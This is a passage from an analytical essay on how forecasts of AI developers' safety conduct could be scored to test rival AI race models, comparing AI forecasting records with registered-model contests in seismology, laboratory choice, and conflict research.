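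Among questions resolving by 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but not statistically significant. The averages were low in both groups. The best interview question for 2030 scored 3.55% of the maximum, and the best popular question in the whole comparison scored 0.28%.

The nine-fold advantage is probably overstated. Seven or eight people supplied the ratings, and the researchers selected most of the interview questions partly because these same forecasters, or stand-ins for the experts, had rated them highly in the quick round. The researchers chose the popular questions by number of users.

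One forecaster also had a large influence on the averages. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would block a substantial number of people from things like voting or using their money. This forecaster gave that a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, a rating equal to 25% of the maximum. Without that rating, the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the average for all the interview questions resolving by 2030 would fall by about a third.

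The study supports the idea that questions designed to be informative can be more informative than popular ones, perhaps by a lot. It doesn't show which individual question is best, because none of the differences between the 2030 questions was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Until the questions start to resolve in 2030, no one can check whether people change their minds as much as they predict.

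The experts and the superforecasters also ranked some questions in nearly opposite order. The question of whether the world will still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence in 2070 scored 14.7% of the maximum with experts and 0.4% with superforecasters. In a test of race models, modellers from each family should therefore supply that family's probabilities, because a ranking based on one side's guesses about the other could be badly wrong.

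### Four questions about developers

The *Conditional Trees* set included a question about an AI race. It resolves Yes by 2030 if the United States and China both spend heavily on AI, collaborate little on research and are roughly equal economically, or if private investment is very high and no single company dominates. Superforecasters rated its usefulness at 0.26% of the maximum, about the same as a popular question on whether an AI will pass a version of the Turing test. The race question would be even less useful for separating families of race models, because a Yes would mean that the conditions for a race existed, which all the families assume. It also mixes evidence about states with evidence about companies.

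A question about conduct is more promising, but the wording matters a great deal. Compare these two:

1. Will Developer B publish a revised safety framework within a year?
2. Will Developer B remove or loosen any of a list of named clauses within 90 days of a rival's next flagship release?

Developers revise their frameworks so often that every account would put the probability of any revision at around 95%. For the question about loosening, the invented model of Developers A and B gives a probability of 19% over three months, or 3% if B ignores A. If race models as a group and the account without a race start at 50% each, the question about any revision removes about 0.04% of the uncertainty between them, while the question about loosening removes 5.2%.

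However, all the race families imply that a competitor that falls behind takes fewer precautions, so even the better question doesn't separate them from one another. Two more questions could:

3. Suppose the developer that leads a named public index announces by 30 June 2027 that it is delaying a training run or a release for safety reasons. Will any developer whose best model scores at least three points lower announce a similar delay within 90 days?
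4. Suppose a named outside evaluator has published reports on unreleased models at both OpenAI and Anthropic by 30 June 2027. Will both companies announce by 31 December 2027 that they are delaying a training run or a release for safety reasons?

Question 3 separates evolutionary models, in which players tend to copy whoever does well, from pacing games, in which a follower races until it catches up. Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 is the kind of event that would meet a condition like Question 3's if Anthropic led the index that day. Question 4 separates pacing games, in which firms hold back if they can see their rivals doing the same, from one-shot contests, in which nobody can reward restraint.

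The probabilities in the table are invented, and only their rough order comes from the models. The table leaves out models of rival states, because the questions are about companies. The last two columns give the expected evidence E, averaged over pairs of accounts.

| Question | Contests | Evolutionary models | Pacing games | No race | E between race families and no race | E among race families |
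|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. B revises its framework | 96% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2. B loosens a clause after a rival's release | 19% | 19% | 19% | 3% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3. A trailing developer follows the leader's delay | 30% | 60% | 15% | 20% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 4. Both companies delay after outside reports | 25% | 40% | 65% | 25% | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The forecast for question 3 is still 20% under the account without a race, because one incident or regulator can delay several developers. The forecast for question 4 isn't very low under any account, because OpenAI and Anthropic both announced delays in the second half of 2026 without any such reports.

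Question 3 is worth 0.48 for separating evolutionary models from pacing games, so six or seven resolved versions would reach odds of 20 to 1 on average. But it resolves only if the leader announces a delay. If the chance of that is 40% in any half-year and a modeller registers a new version every six months, reaching 20 to 1 would take about eight years. The condition in question 2 is met far more often, because rivals release flagship models several times a year. A test of race models in general could therefore finish well before a test of one family against another.

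The ranking also depends on how much the models in a family disagree. The 65% forecast for pacing games in question 4 could be an average of 90% for versions in which firms pace and 25% for versions in which they race, with a little over 60% of the weight on pacing. But when firms see each other's progress only after a lag, joint racing is always an equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's game, so a modeler could put more weight on racing. If that weight were 80%, the family's forecast would fall to 38%, and the expected evidence between pacing games and contests would drop from 0.34 to 0.04.

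The same weakness appears under Atkinson and Fedorov's criterion. If companies regularly delayed together after outside reports, no version of the contest would fit. If they rarely did, the contests would fit, but so would the pacing games in which firms race. Question 3 has a similar problem. If trailing developers regularly copied the leader's delays, no version of the pacing game would fit, because the follower races in every equilibrium. If they never did, the pacing game would fit, but so would evolutionary models with low danger, in which the most common strategy is to always play unsafe. The modellers could reduce this overlap by registering in advance how dangerous they think the race is, which would restrict each family to fewer versions.

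## What have scored forecasts about AI shown so far?

Nobody is known to have scored a race model's forecasts, but several groups have scored other forecasts about AI. Most of these are about what AI systems will be able to do and how fast they will improve. Race models need such quantities as inputs, especially the distance between the leader and its rivals. Only a small share of the forecasts are about what developers and governments will do.

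### A scenario graded by its own authors

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the part of *AI 2027* that covers 2025, mainly using a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that a quantity moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. The actual gain was about a fifth of the predicted gain, so on the simplest calculation the multiplier is about 0.2.

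The group graded 15 quantitative predictions. It sorted them into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace, a range it summarises as roughly 65%. Without the categories, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly on pace. If those seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged about 53%.

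The group prefers the lower figure because most of its uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. This reason is sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether the results influenced the choice of weights. Registering the weights beforehand would have removed that doubt.

It was also unclear what the forecast had been. One prediction concerned the length of coding tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error, but 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model. The scenario was therefore either well ahead of reality or almost exactly right, depending on which of the two was the forecast. An archived copy of the code, with a note identifying the output that was the forecast, would have removed the ambiguity.

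The score for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, had a different problem. After the forecast was published, METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers took longer when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025, and its estimate for late 2025 ended up about where it had originally placed early 2025, so uplift had hardly grown when measured against the old numbers. One of the graders, replying to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, explained that the score of 17% mostly reflects a change of mind about the level of uplift, not its growth. In another reply, the AI Futures Project conceded that the grade it had given itself was arguably too harsh.

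The scenario's one prediction about the structure of the race was that other companies would be three to nine months behind its fictional leader, OpenBrain. The graders now think the lead among the top US companies is more like zero to two months. The 65% does not include this miss, because the group treated it as a qualitative prediction.

The result on the size of the lead may be the most important one for race models, because the lead helps determine how safely firms behave in both Armstrong and colleagues' contest and Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game. In the invented example of Developers A and B, gaps of two, four or six months gave a 33% chance that B would loosen a commitment. With gaps of zero, one or two months, all equally likely, the same model would give 10%. A modeller who had taken the gap from *AI 2027* could have registered a forecast three times too high, even with the right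 model of how companies react.

The forecast gave a range without a probability, so nobody can say how badly it missed. If it had spread its probability evenly over three to nine months and the true lead was one month, its continuous ranked probability score would be 4 months, compared with about 1.2 for a forecast spread evenly over zero to six months. It is also unclear how to measure the lead. One reader objected in the comments that the companies are ahead in different areas, so no single company leads, and that the graders had not said which company they meant. A registered version could count the months between the first developer reaching a given score on a named index and the second developer reaching it.

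The AI Futures Project later re-evaluated the predictions and found that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario, up from an earlier estimate of 65%. This increase doesn't make the scenario's account of why companies race any more credible. The figure measures only the speed of events, so no value of it could count against that account.

### What OpenAI would report about its own models

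The AI 2025 survey asked its 421 respondents for probabilities. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked about the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the respondents and the exact questions. The respondents came largely through the social media and mailing list of AI Digest, a website that explains AI, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the outcomes.

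| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI reports at least Medium risk for cybersecurity | 60% | Yes |
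| OpenAI reports at least Medium risk for model autonomy | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI reports at least High risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI reports at least High risk for persuasion | 40% | Void |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

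The benchmark forecasts look accurate, though the best of them was partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30% too low before the announcement and 10% too high after it. The nearly perfect overall median of 40% combines forecasts from both periods.

SWE-bench Verified also turned out to be a less reliable measure than forecasters could have known. In a February 2026 audit, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so flawed tests may explain part of the overshoot.

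The four questions about OpenAI are the most relevant to race models. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated how dangerous its models were before safeguards, on four levels from Low to Critical. Each question was whether OpenAI would *report* a given level, so the answer depended on both what the models could do and what the company chose to say about them. OpenAI also had a reason not to report High, because released models at that level were supposed to have safeguards. Respondents gave probabilities of 30% and 40% on the two questions about High, and 60% and 65% on the two about Medium.

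On the three questions that resolved, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258 and an average log score of 0.72. A forecast of 50% on every question would have scored slightly better on both. Three questions are too few to show much, but the good record of forecasts about benchmarks may not carry over to forecasts about conduct.

Even that result depends on a disputed resolution. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its framework with one that tracks biological and chemical risk differently. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the question about these threats would therefore resolve as ambiguous. Epoch AI nevertheless counts it as a Yes, arguing that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition of High. If the judge had voided the question, the average Brier score would have been 0.14, and the forecasters would have looked clearly better than chance.

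OpenAI's new framework no longer included persuasion. The company said it would handle that risk through other means, such as rules against using its tools for political campaigning. The survey could only record its question as void, even though race models are meant to explain why a developer would drop a category of risk from its safety framework. A question on whether persuasion would still be in the framework at the end of 2025 would have captured the change.

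In explaining their answers, some respondents said they expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report dangerous capabilities, and expected companies not to publish high scores on Cybench because these would invite scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why the medians were too low on both questions. A race model could easily imply the same reluctance. The outcomes are only weak evidence against that idea, because the respondents also underestimated the models themselves, in particular how much they could help people without expertise in biology.

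Respondents' largest error was in forecasting revenue. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but the figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far short of the actual $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she predicted about $17 billion, though she was too optimistic about most of the benchmarks. In race models where the prize drives the speed, an error this large in the value of the prize matters more than an error of a few points on a coding test.

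The questions were also open on Metaculus. After the two questions about Medium risk had resolved, the community forecasts in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* were closer to the outcome than the survey's medians for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue. They were further away for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, where the community forecast was 59.8%, so having more information did not reliably improve accuracy.

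### Scores that did not separate the schools

Forecasters in the AI 2025 survey disagreed strongly about when human-level machines would arrive, but those who expected them by 2030 scored about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later. Their average scores were −0.014 and +0.059 respectively, where higher is better, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

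A larger and older study found much the same. From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the others specialists in AI, climate, nuclear or biological risk. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, but the tournament was too small to detect one of this size, which would take about 480 people in each group under the usual assumptions.

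The groups tied overall but differed greatly on AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
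| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the ratios makes the four outcomes about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts. That would be strong evidence for the experts if the outcomes were independent, but all four reflect the rapid improvement of language models. If they count as a single question, the factor is about 2.8. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Their median forecast was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. In both fields, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, but they were closer to the actual outcomes only in AI.

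The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the short-run scores don't yet show which school has the more credible view of the long run.

One likely reason is that the schools did not disagree enough about the resolved questions. Epoch AI gives an example from the debate on timelines. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades, disagree largely about what benchmark scores mean, so both could predict the same scores for next year. A test of race models can avoid this problem by keeping only the questions on which the models differ. The tournament's organisers chose questions for their relevance to threats to humanity in general, and had to sort participants into schools by their other opinions.

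Individual forecasters in the tournament, including the superforecasters, also failed to beat either of two simple baselines, a "no change" rule and a rule that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both rules. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

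A single race model is more like a single forecaster than a crowd. It will probably score worse than a forecast of "no change" in a quiet year, and questions about pauses before 2026 would have been a clear example. The median of several race models might do better, but a good median score would be little evidence of which model is right.

The questions that resolve in 2030 may be more revealing. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A Yes would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by nine, while a No would reduce them by only about 8%.

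### How much of the record concerns conduct

The longest record of scored AI forecasts that regularly covers companies and governments is in the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

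They have also sorted most of their earlier predictions by subject. Six predictions on policy and four on geopolitics produced four hits, three partial hits and three misses. Predictions about industry did better, with seven hits out of ten. Many of the misses came true after their deadlines. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They marked it a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of export controls. Registering several deadlines for each prediction would help here too.

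These results can't be converted into a Bayes factor because the predictions have no probabilities. The authors prefer bold calls because predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing", but a hit rate of 57% could be excellent or poor depending on how likely the events were. Grading partial hits also takes judgment. The State of AI Report gave one to the prediction that early implementation of the EU AI Act would be softer than expected, because the European Commission was phasing in obligations and relying first on a voluntary code, but another judge could have called it a hit.

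| Record | Scored so far | Share about the conduct of developers or states | Probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 15 quantitative predictions | None in the main categories (compute, coding, research speed, revenue and valuation) | No |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 38 questions | Some at most, on nuclear and biological weapons | Yes |
| AI 2025 survey | 10 of 11 questions | 3, all on what OpenAI reports | Yes |
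| State of AI Report | 69 predictions | 10 on policy and geopolitics, plus some of those on industry and safety | No |

In the influential 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027 and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written by someone else, rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. The grader thinks this error bears on the essay's geopolitical argument, which is plausible because a lead is worth less if rivals can download models close to the frontier. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

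There appears to be no scored set of forecasts devoted to how AI developers or states behave. Forecasting platforms have individual questions on pauses and joint statements, but nobody has collected them into a record with a common score and baseline. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, with a running record of each type of forecaster's accuracy. Their proposal covers capabilities, but the tournaments could include questions about safety frameworks and export controls with little extra work. Individual forecasters leave the same gap. Cotra's list for 2026 gives dates, medians and probabilities for time horizons, revenue, public opinion, the automation of research and an unrecoverable loss of control, but no forecast of whether any developer will loosen its precautions.

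## What happened when other fields registered and scored rival models?

Since 2006, seismologists have kept a common record in which rival models forecast the same events under the same rules. AI forecasting still has no such record. Economists have run similar contests on forecasting people's choices in the laboratory, and political scientists have run them on deaths in armed conflict. In a fourth case, a study tested whether game theorists can forecast what competing parties will do, though it used real disputes that were already over.

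### Earthquakes in California

In 2000 the Southern California Earthquake Center set up the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) working group. Some members estimated earthquake risk by extrapolating from past earthquakes, while others started from mapped faults or from satellite measurements of how the ground deforms. They had until 1 January 2006 to submit forecasts for the following five years.

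*Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts* (Lee, Turcotte and colleagues, 2011) describes a test whose organisers divided California and its surroundings into 7,682 cells, each about 10 kilometres across. They asked forecasters how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more to expect in each cell, and used a named public catalogue to determine which earthquakes counted. They chose the 4.95 threshold because they expected at least 20 such earthquakes in five years, but only about two of magnitude 6 or more.

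Thirty-one earthquakes qualified, in 22 cells. One was a magnitude 7.2 earthquake just south of the US-Mexico border in April 2010, and Lee and colleagues associate 16 of the other 30 with it. Eight of those 16 were aftershocks, and the other eight were a swarm in the same area in the years before.

*Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 forecasts and found that Helmstetter and colleagues' was the best, with or without aftershocks. That forecast smoothed the locations of earthquakes since 1981, including tiny ones, over the surrounding area and assumed that larger earthquakes would occur in the same places. This is an elaborate version of a "no change" baseline. Forecasts based on faults or ground deformation, which represent more of the causes of earthquakes, did worse.

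Lee and colleagues rescaled seven of the forecasts to the same total and scored them in three ways. The table shows four of the seven, named after the researchers who submitted them. The log-likelihood is the total log score with its sign reversed, so higher is better.

| Forecast | Cells where it gave the highest probability | Average probability in the 22 cells | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
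| Helmstetter and colleagues | 4 | 2.8% | −114 |
| Holliday and colleagues | 8 | 2.5% | −123 |
| Ebel and colleagues | 1 | 1.5% | −123 |
| Wiemer and Schorlemmer | 6 | 2.7% | −129 |

A forecast that treated every cell alike would have given each one 0.29%, so the best average is about ten times better than chance.

A lead of nine in log-likelihood means that the outcomes were about 8,000 times as probable under the Helmstetter forecast as under either runner-up. That figure treats the 22 cells as independent, but nine of them lie around the 2010 earthquake. Without those cells, the ratio falls to about 1,900 against the Holliday forecast and about 50 against Ebel's. The test therefore separated the winner from its rivals fairly clearly, though much of its lead over Ebel's forecast came from one cluster.

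Wiemer and Schorlemmer came second on average probability but only fifth of seven on log-likelihood, mostly because of a single cell. They had given it a probability of about 1 in 6 million, and an earthquake occurred there in June 2007. If they had given that cell the 0.29% that a uniform forecast gives it, they would have come second on log-likelihood too. A minimum for every registered probability would have prevented this.

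*Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California* (Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer, 2017) compared the unchanged RELM forecasts with the earthquakes of 2011–2015. Excluding aftershocks, there were 12, down from 17 in the first five years. Eleven RELM forecasts, including the earlier winner, had predicted too many. The winner had beaten the US Geological Survey's model in the first period, but in the second the difference was not statistically significant. Several forecasts covered only southern California, where three or four earthquakes occurred, and one of the standard tests can't reject any forecast when fewer than five earthquakes occur.

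Newer versions are not always better either. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) presents an update of the winning model and applies it to the 12 earthquakes in the first half of the RELM test. The 12 outcomes together were about nine times as probable under the old version. This is weak evidence because five of the 12 earthquakes were in one part of Baja California, but it is a reason to keep old versions on the record.

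### Fifty thousand next-day forecasts

RELM's successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), began work in 2007 and by 2018 was testing more than 400 models and versions at four centres. Modellers must specify their forecasts fully, "with zero degrees of freedom", and everyone agrees on the data and tests in advance (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018, *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*). If a model's forecasts change over time, the centre keeps the source code and runs it itself. Schorlemmer and colleagues still call the lack of data the main limitation on testing.

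*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 51,625 next-day forecasts that 27 models produced between August 2007 and August 2018. Each model automatically recalculated its forecast at midnight from the latest earthquakes. The magnitude threshold was one unit lower than in RELM, and 597 earthquakes qualified.

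Whether the models passed depended on whether the test assumed that earthquakes occur independently. One model expected 678 earthquakes over 11 years, and 579 occurred. If earthquakes were independent, the count would normally be within about 51 of the forecast, so the model fails. But earthquakes cluster, which makes counts vary much more, and the model passes a test that allows for this. Of the 21 models in the main analysis, only two passed the first test, and all but one passed the second. A race modeller who expects three pauses in a year and sees none, or eight, faces the same problem if one incident can make several companies pause.

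The rankings also changed from one period to the next. The STEP model was clearly the best until January 2009. Over the next 20 months it tied with a rival. STEP did better after a large earthquake in January 2010, and the rival did slightly better after another in April. Over a few months in 2012, with 27 earthquakes in 15 cells, neither of the two leading models was significantly better than a forecast that never changed. Newer models took the lead from 2013.

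Two versions of one model differed only in how widely they spread each past earthquake over the map. The version with the narrower spread was significantly better over three and a half years, so the researchers learned that this change had helped. Race modellers could register pairs of versions that differ in one feature, such as whether developers react to rivals. Bayona and colleagues also found a model whose code gave an earthquake rate thousands of times higher than its published description did. They recommend reviewing the code, so a registration checklist could require someone to confirm that the archived program reproduces the numbers in the paper.

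Models of physical processes have had a mixed record. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that the first generation did poorly on the aftershocks of a 1992 Californian earthquake, while a second generation did much better on a 2010–2012 sequence in New Zealand. Both tests used past data, which the modellers could have known about. The improvement is encouraging for people who model mechanisms, but it took many years and many earthquakes.

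### Choices in the laboratory

Ido Erev, Eyal Ert, Alvin Roth and colleagues started their competitions because studies of how people learn to make choices kept supporting different models. Small data sets, which are easy to overfit, were one cause. According to the *Choice Prediction Competition* web page, the organisers run a large experiment on randomly drawn choice problems and publish the results, and other researchers fit their models to them. The organisers then run a second experiment on new problems of the same kind, and the models compete to predict the results.

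*A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010) reports on the first three contests, and its 2009 working paper version summarises the winners. When people read a description of each gamble, a version of prospect theory with random variation added predicted their choices best. Prospect theory holds that people judge gains and losses against a reference point and misjudge probabilities. When people learned about the gambles by trying them, the best predictions came from models that assume people rely on a few past experiences. For repeated choices, such a model beat more popular models, including reinforcement learning, in which people gradually adjust their tendencies.

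All the tasks were choices between gambles, but which theory won depended on whether people had read about the options or tried them. Likewise, a race model that predicts safety frameworks well might do badly on export controls.

The organisers then turned to games, which are closer to races. In March 2010, 120 students played 40 "market entry" games in groups of four. In each round, players chose between staying out and entering a risky market, where the payoff fell as more players entered. Each student played ten games of 50 rounds, for a total of 60,000 choices. The organisers published the data in April and gave other researchers until September to submit a computer program that could predict behaviour in an unseen game from its payoffs.

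In the first experiment, the equilibrium predictions were close to the students' behavior on average but far off in some individual games. In equilibrium, players would enter 51% of the time on average across the games. The students entered 56% of the time in the first half of each game and 54% in the second. But in one game, the equilibrium was between 25% and 33%, and the students entered 65% and then 58% of the time. Entering that game was a gamble that either won 80 or lost 90, and the equilibrium predictions were generally worse when the gambles were larger. Averaging over many questions could similarly make an equilibrium race model look more accurate than it is.

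Laboratory experiments can produce many outcomes. *All raw data for CPC18*, from a 2018 contest, contains 694,500 choices. They are not all independent, because people have habits. In the market entry games, a person's rate of entry in one game had an average correlation of 0.25 with their rate in another. But the organisers can always recruit more people and draw more games, whereas race modellers cannot recruit more companies.

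### Real disputes

Of the four cases, Kesten Green's studies are the closest in subject to AI races because they tested forecasts of what parties to a conflict would decide. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) gave descriptions of six real conflicts to 21 game theorists, who made 99 forecasts by choosing the most likely decision from a list. Students did the same using unaided judgement. Other students role-played the parties, and the decision they reached served as the forecast.

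Role-play was the most accurate method, followed by the game theorists and then the unaided students. But the game theorists' lead over the students came almost entirely from one conflict. *Role Play Works* reports that in the five conflicts where the parties interacted, the game theorists were right 28% of the time and the unaided students 27%.

*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the comparison to eight conflicts, including five from the earlier research.

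| Method | Forecasts | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Students, unaided judgement | 357 | 32% |
| Students, role-play | 105 | 62% |

Green also had forecasters list similar past conflicts and compare them with the new one. Their forecasts were right 45% of the time.

Critics raised several issues with the design of the first study. *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a commentary, argues that some features favoured game theory, so role-play's real advantage was probably larger than the 44% reduction in errors Green had found. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied that his commentators' concerns did not threaten his conclusion.

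The small number of conflicts is probably the more serious weakness. *Assessing Game Theory* stresses that the first study had more than 1,100 participants, but they all forecast the same six conflicts. Role-play beat the other methods in five of them. If the three methods were equally good, the chance of a particular one winning at least five would be about 2%, so the advantage is unlikely to be luck. It could still be specific to these conflicts, and someone wrote the descriptions and lists of options after the real decisions had been made. The forecasts also didn't include probabilities.

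Green's study tested game theorists rather than game theory itself, because each expert used personal judgement to apply the theory to a case, and another expert could have applied it differently. A modeller who registers a race model fills the gap between theory and case with auxiliary assumptions. Green's figures suggest that experts who fill it informally forecast little better than students. Race modellers who want a demanding baseline could add a role-play in which people take the parts of two developers and their regulators, and register the share of groups in which, say, the trailing developer loosens a commitment.

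### Deaths in armed conflict

VIEWS is a conflict-forecasting project based mainly at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Its first competition asked for predictions of the change in battle-related deaths. The second asked for predictions of the number of deaths and the uncertainty around it (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, 2024). According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), a report by one entrant, teams had to submit forecasts by the end of June 2024 for each country and month from July 2024 to June 2025. The organisers stored the forecasts securely until the outcomes were known.

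Both papers date from 2024, before the last of these outcomes, so neither contains final scores against a no-change baseline. That baseline will probably be hard to beat. In the first competition, it forecast zero change everywhere, which is correct for every country that stays at peace. For the second, a modeller would build it by carrying recent death counts forward and adding a spread. Individual forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could not beat a no-change baseline, and a typical conflict model may not either.

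The outcomes are also not independent, because wars usually last for many months. About 190 countries and 12 months make roughly 2,300 outcomes a year, but if the correlation between months in the same country were 0.8, the effective number would be about 230. Most countries have no battle deaths in most months, and all sensible models forecast close to zero for those months. The evidence that separates the models therefore comes mainly from a few dozen countries, especially from wars that start, stop or suddenly escalate.

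### Where AI developers and states fall

| Case | Outcomes | Are they independent? | Can the forecasts change them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice competitions | 60,000 choices in one experiment | Mostly, and the organisers can add more | No |
| VIEWS | About 2,300 a year | Strongly linked within a country | Possibly, but the organisers kept them sealed |
| CSEP next-day forecasts | 597 earthquakes in 11 years | Clustered | No |
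| RELM | 31 earthquakes in five years | Over half linked to one earthquake | No |
| Green's conflicts | 8 in total | Mostly | No, they were already over |
| AI developers and states | About 36 usable questions in a busy year | Strongly linked | Yes |

In number of outcomes, the AI questions are closest to RELM. The 36 questions a year might be equivalent to between 6 and 13 independent ones, and RELM had about six earthquakes a year, or three to four without aftershocks. Each earthquake was still informative enough to help separate the leading forecasts, because it could have struck any of thousands of cells and a forecast's score depended heavily on which one. The winner led by nine over 22 cells, or 0.41 per cell, which is more than a yes-or-no question provides when two models give probabilities of 70% and 30%.

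Race modellers can partly copy this by asking which company will act instead of whether a particular company will. Suppose one model gives the three companies furthest behind a 30%, 20% and 10% chance of being the first of twelve to loosen a named clause, and splits the remaining 40% equally among the other nine. A rival model gives all twelve the same chance. If the first model is right, its natural-log score will beat the rival's by 0.33 on average. A yes-or-no question about only the company furthest behind would give an average lead of 0.20. The gain depends on the model being detailed enough to rank the companies, and most published race models have only two or a few identical players.

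Seismologists can also get more outcomes to score by including smaller earthquakes, since earthquakes become about ten times as common with each unit decrease in magnitude. That relation is well established, but no comparable law connects minor edits to a safety framework with the abandonment of its main commitments. The seismologists also had decades of earthquake records to calibrate their models, while the first known pause in training by a leading AI developer took place in 2026.

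Like the parties to the conflicts that VIEWS forecasts, and unlike earthquake faults, AI developers and governments can read a forecast and act on it. Race modellers could borrow the practice of sealed submission, publishing only a hash of the forecast file and revealing the file when the questions resolve. But a modeller could then seal ten contradictory files and open only the most accurate one. To prevent this, the platform or another independent body would have to hold the files, publish how many each modeller had submitted, and open all of them.

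## Does accuracy on near-term events carry over to the rest of the race?

The events that anyone can score in the next few years come from an ordinary commercial period, in which several companies compete for customers and a company that falls behind can try again with its next model. But people use race models to reason about a later period, when the stakes may be higher, only two or three developers may be left, and governments may have taken control of them. A race model could forecast clause changes and training delays well and still be wrong about that later period.

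A model's score on near-term events is evidence of how accurate it will be later in the race if competitors still choose by the same rule, their payoffs have not changed, and the quantities their choices depend on stay within the range that the scored events covered.

### The pacing game under these conditions

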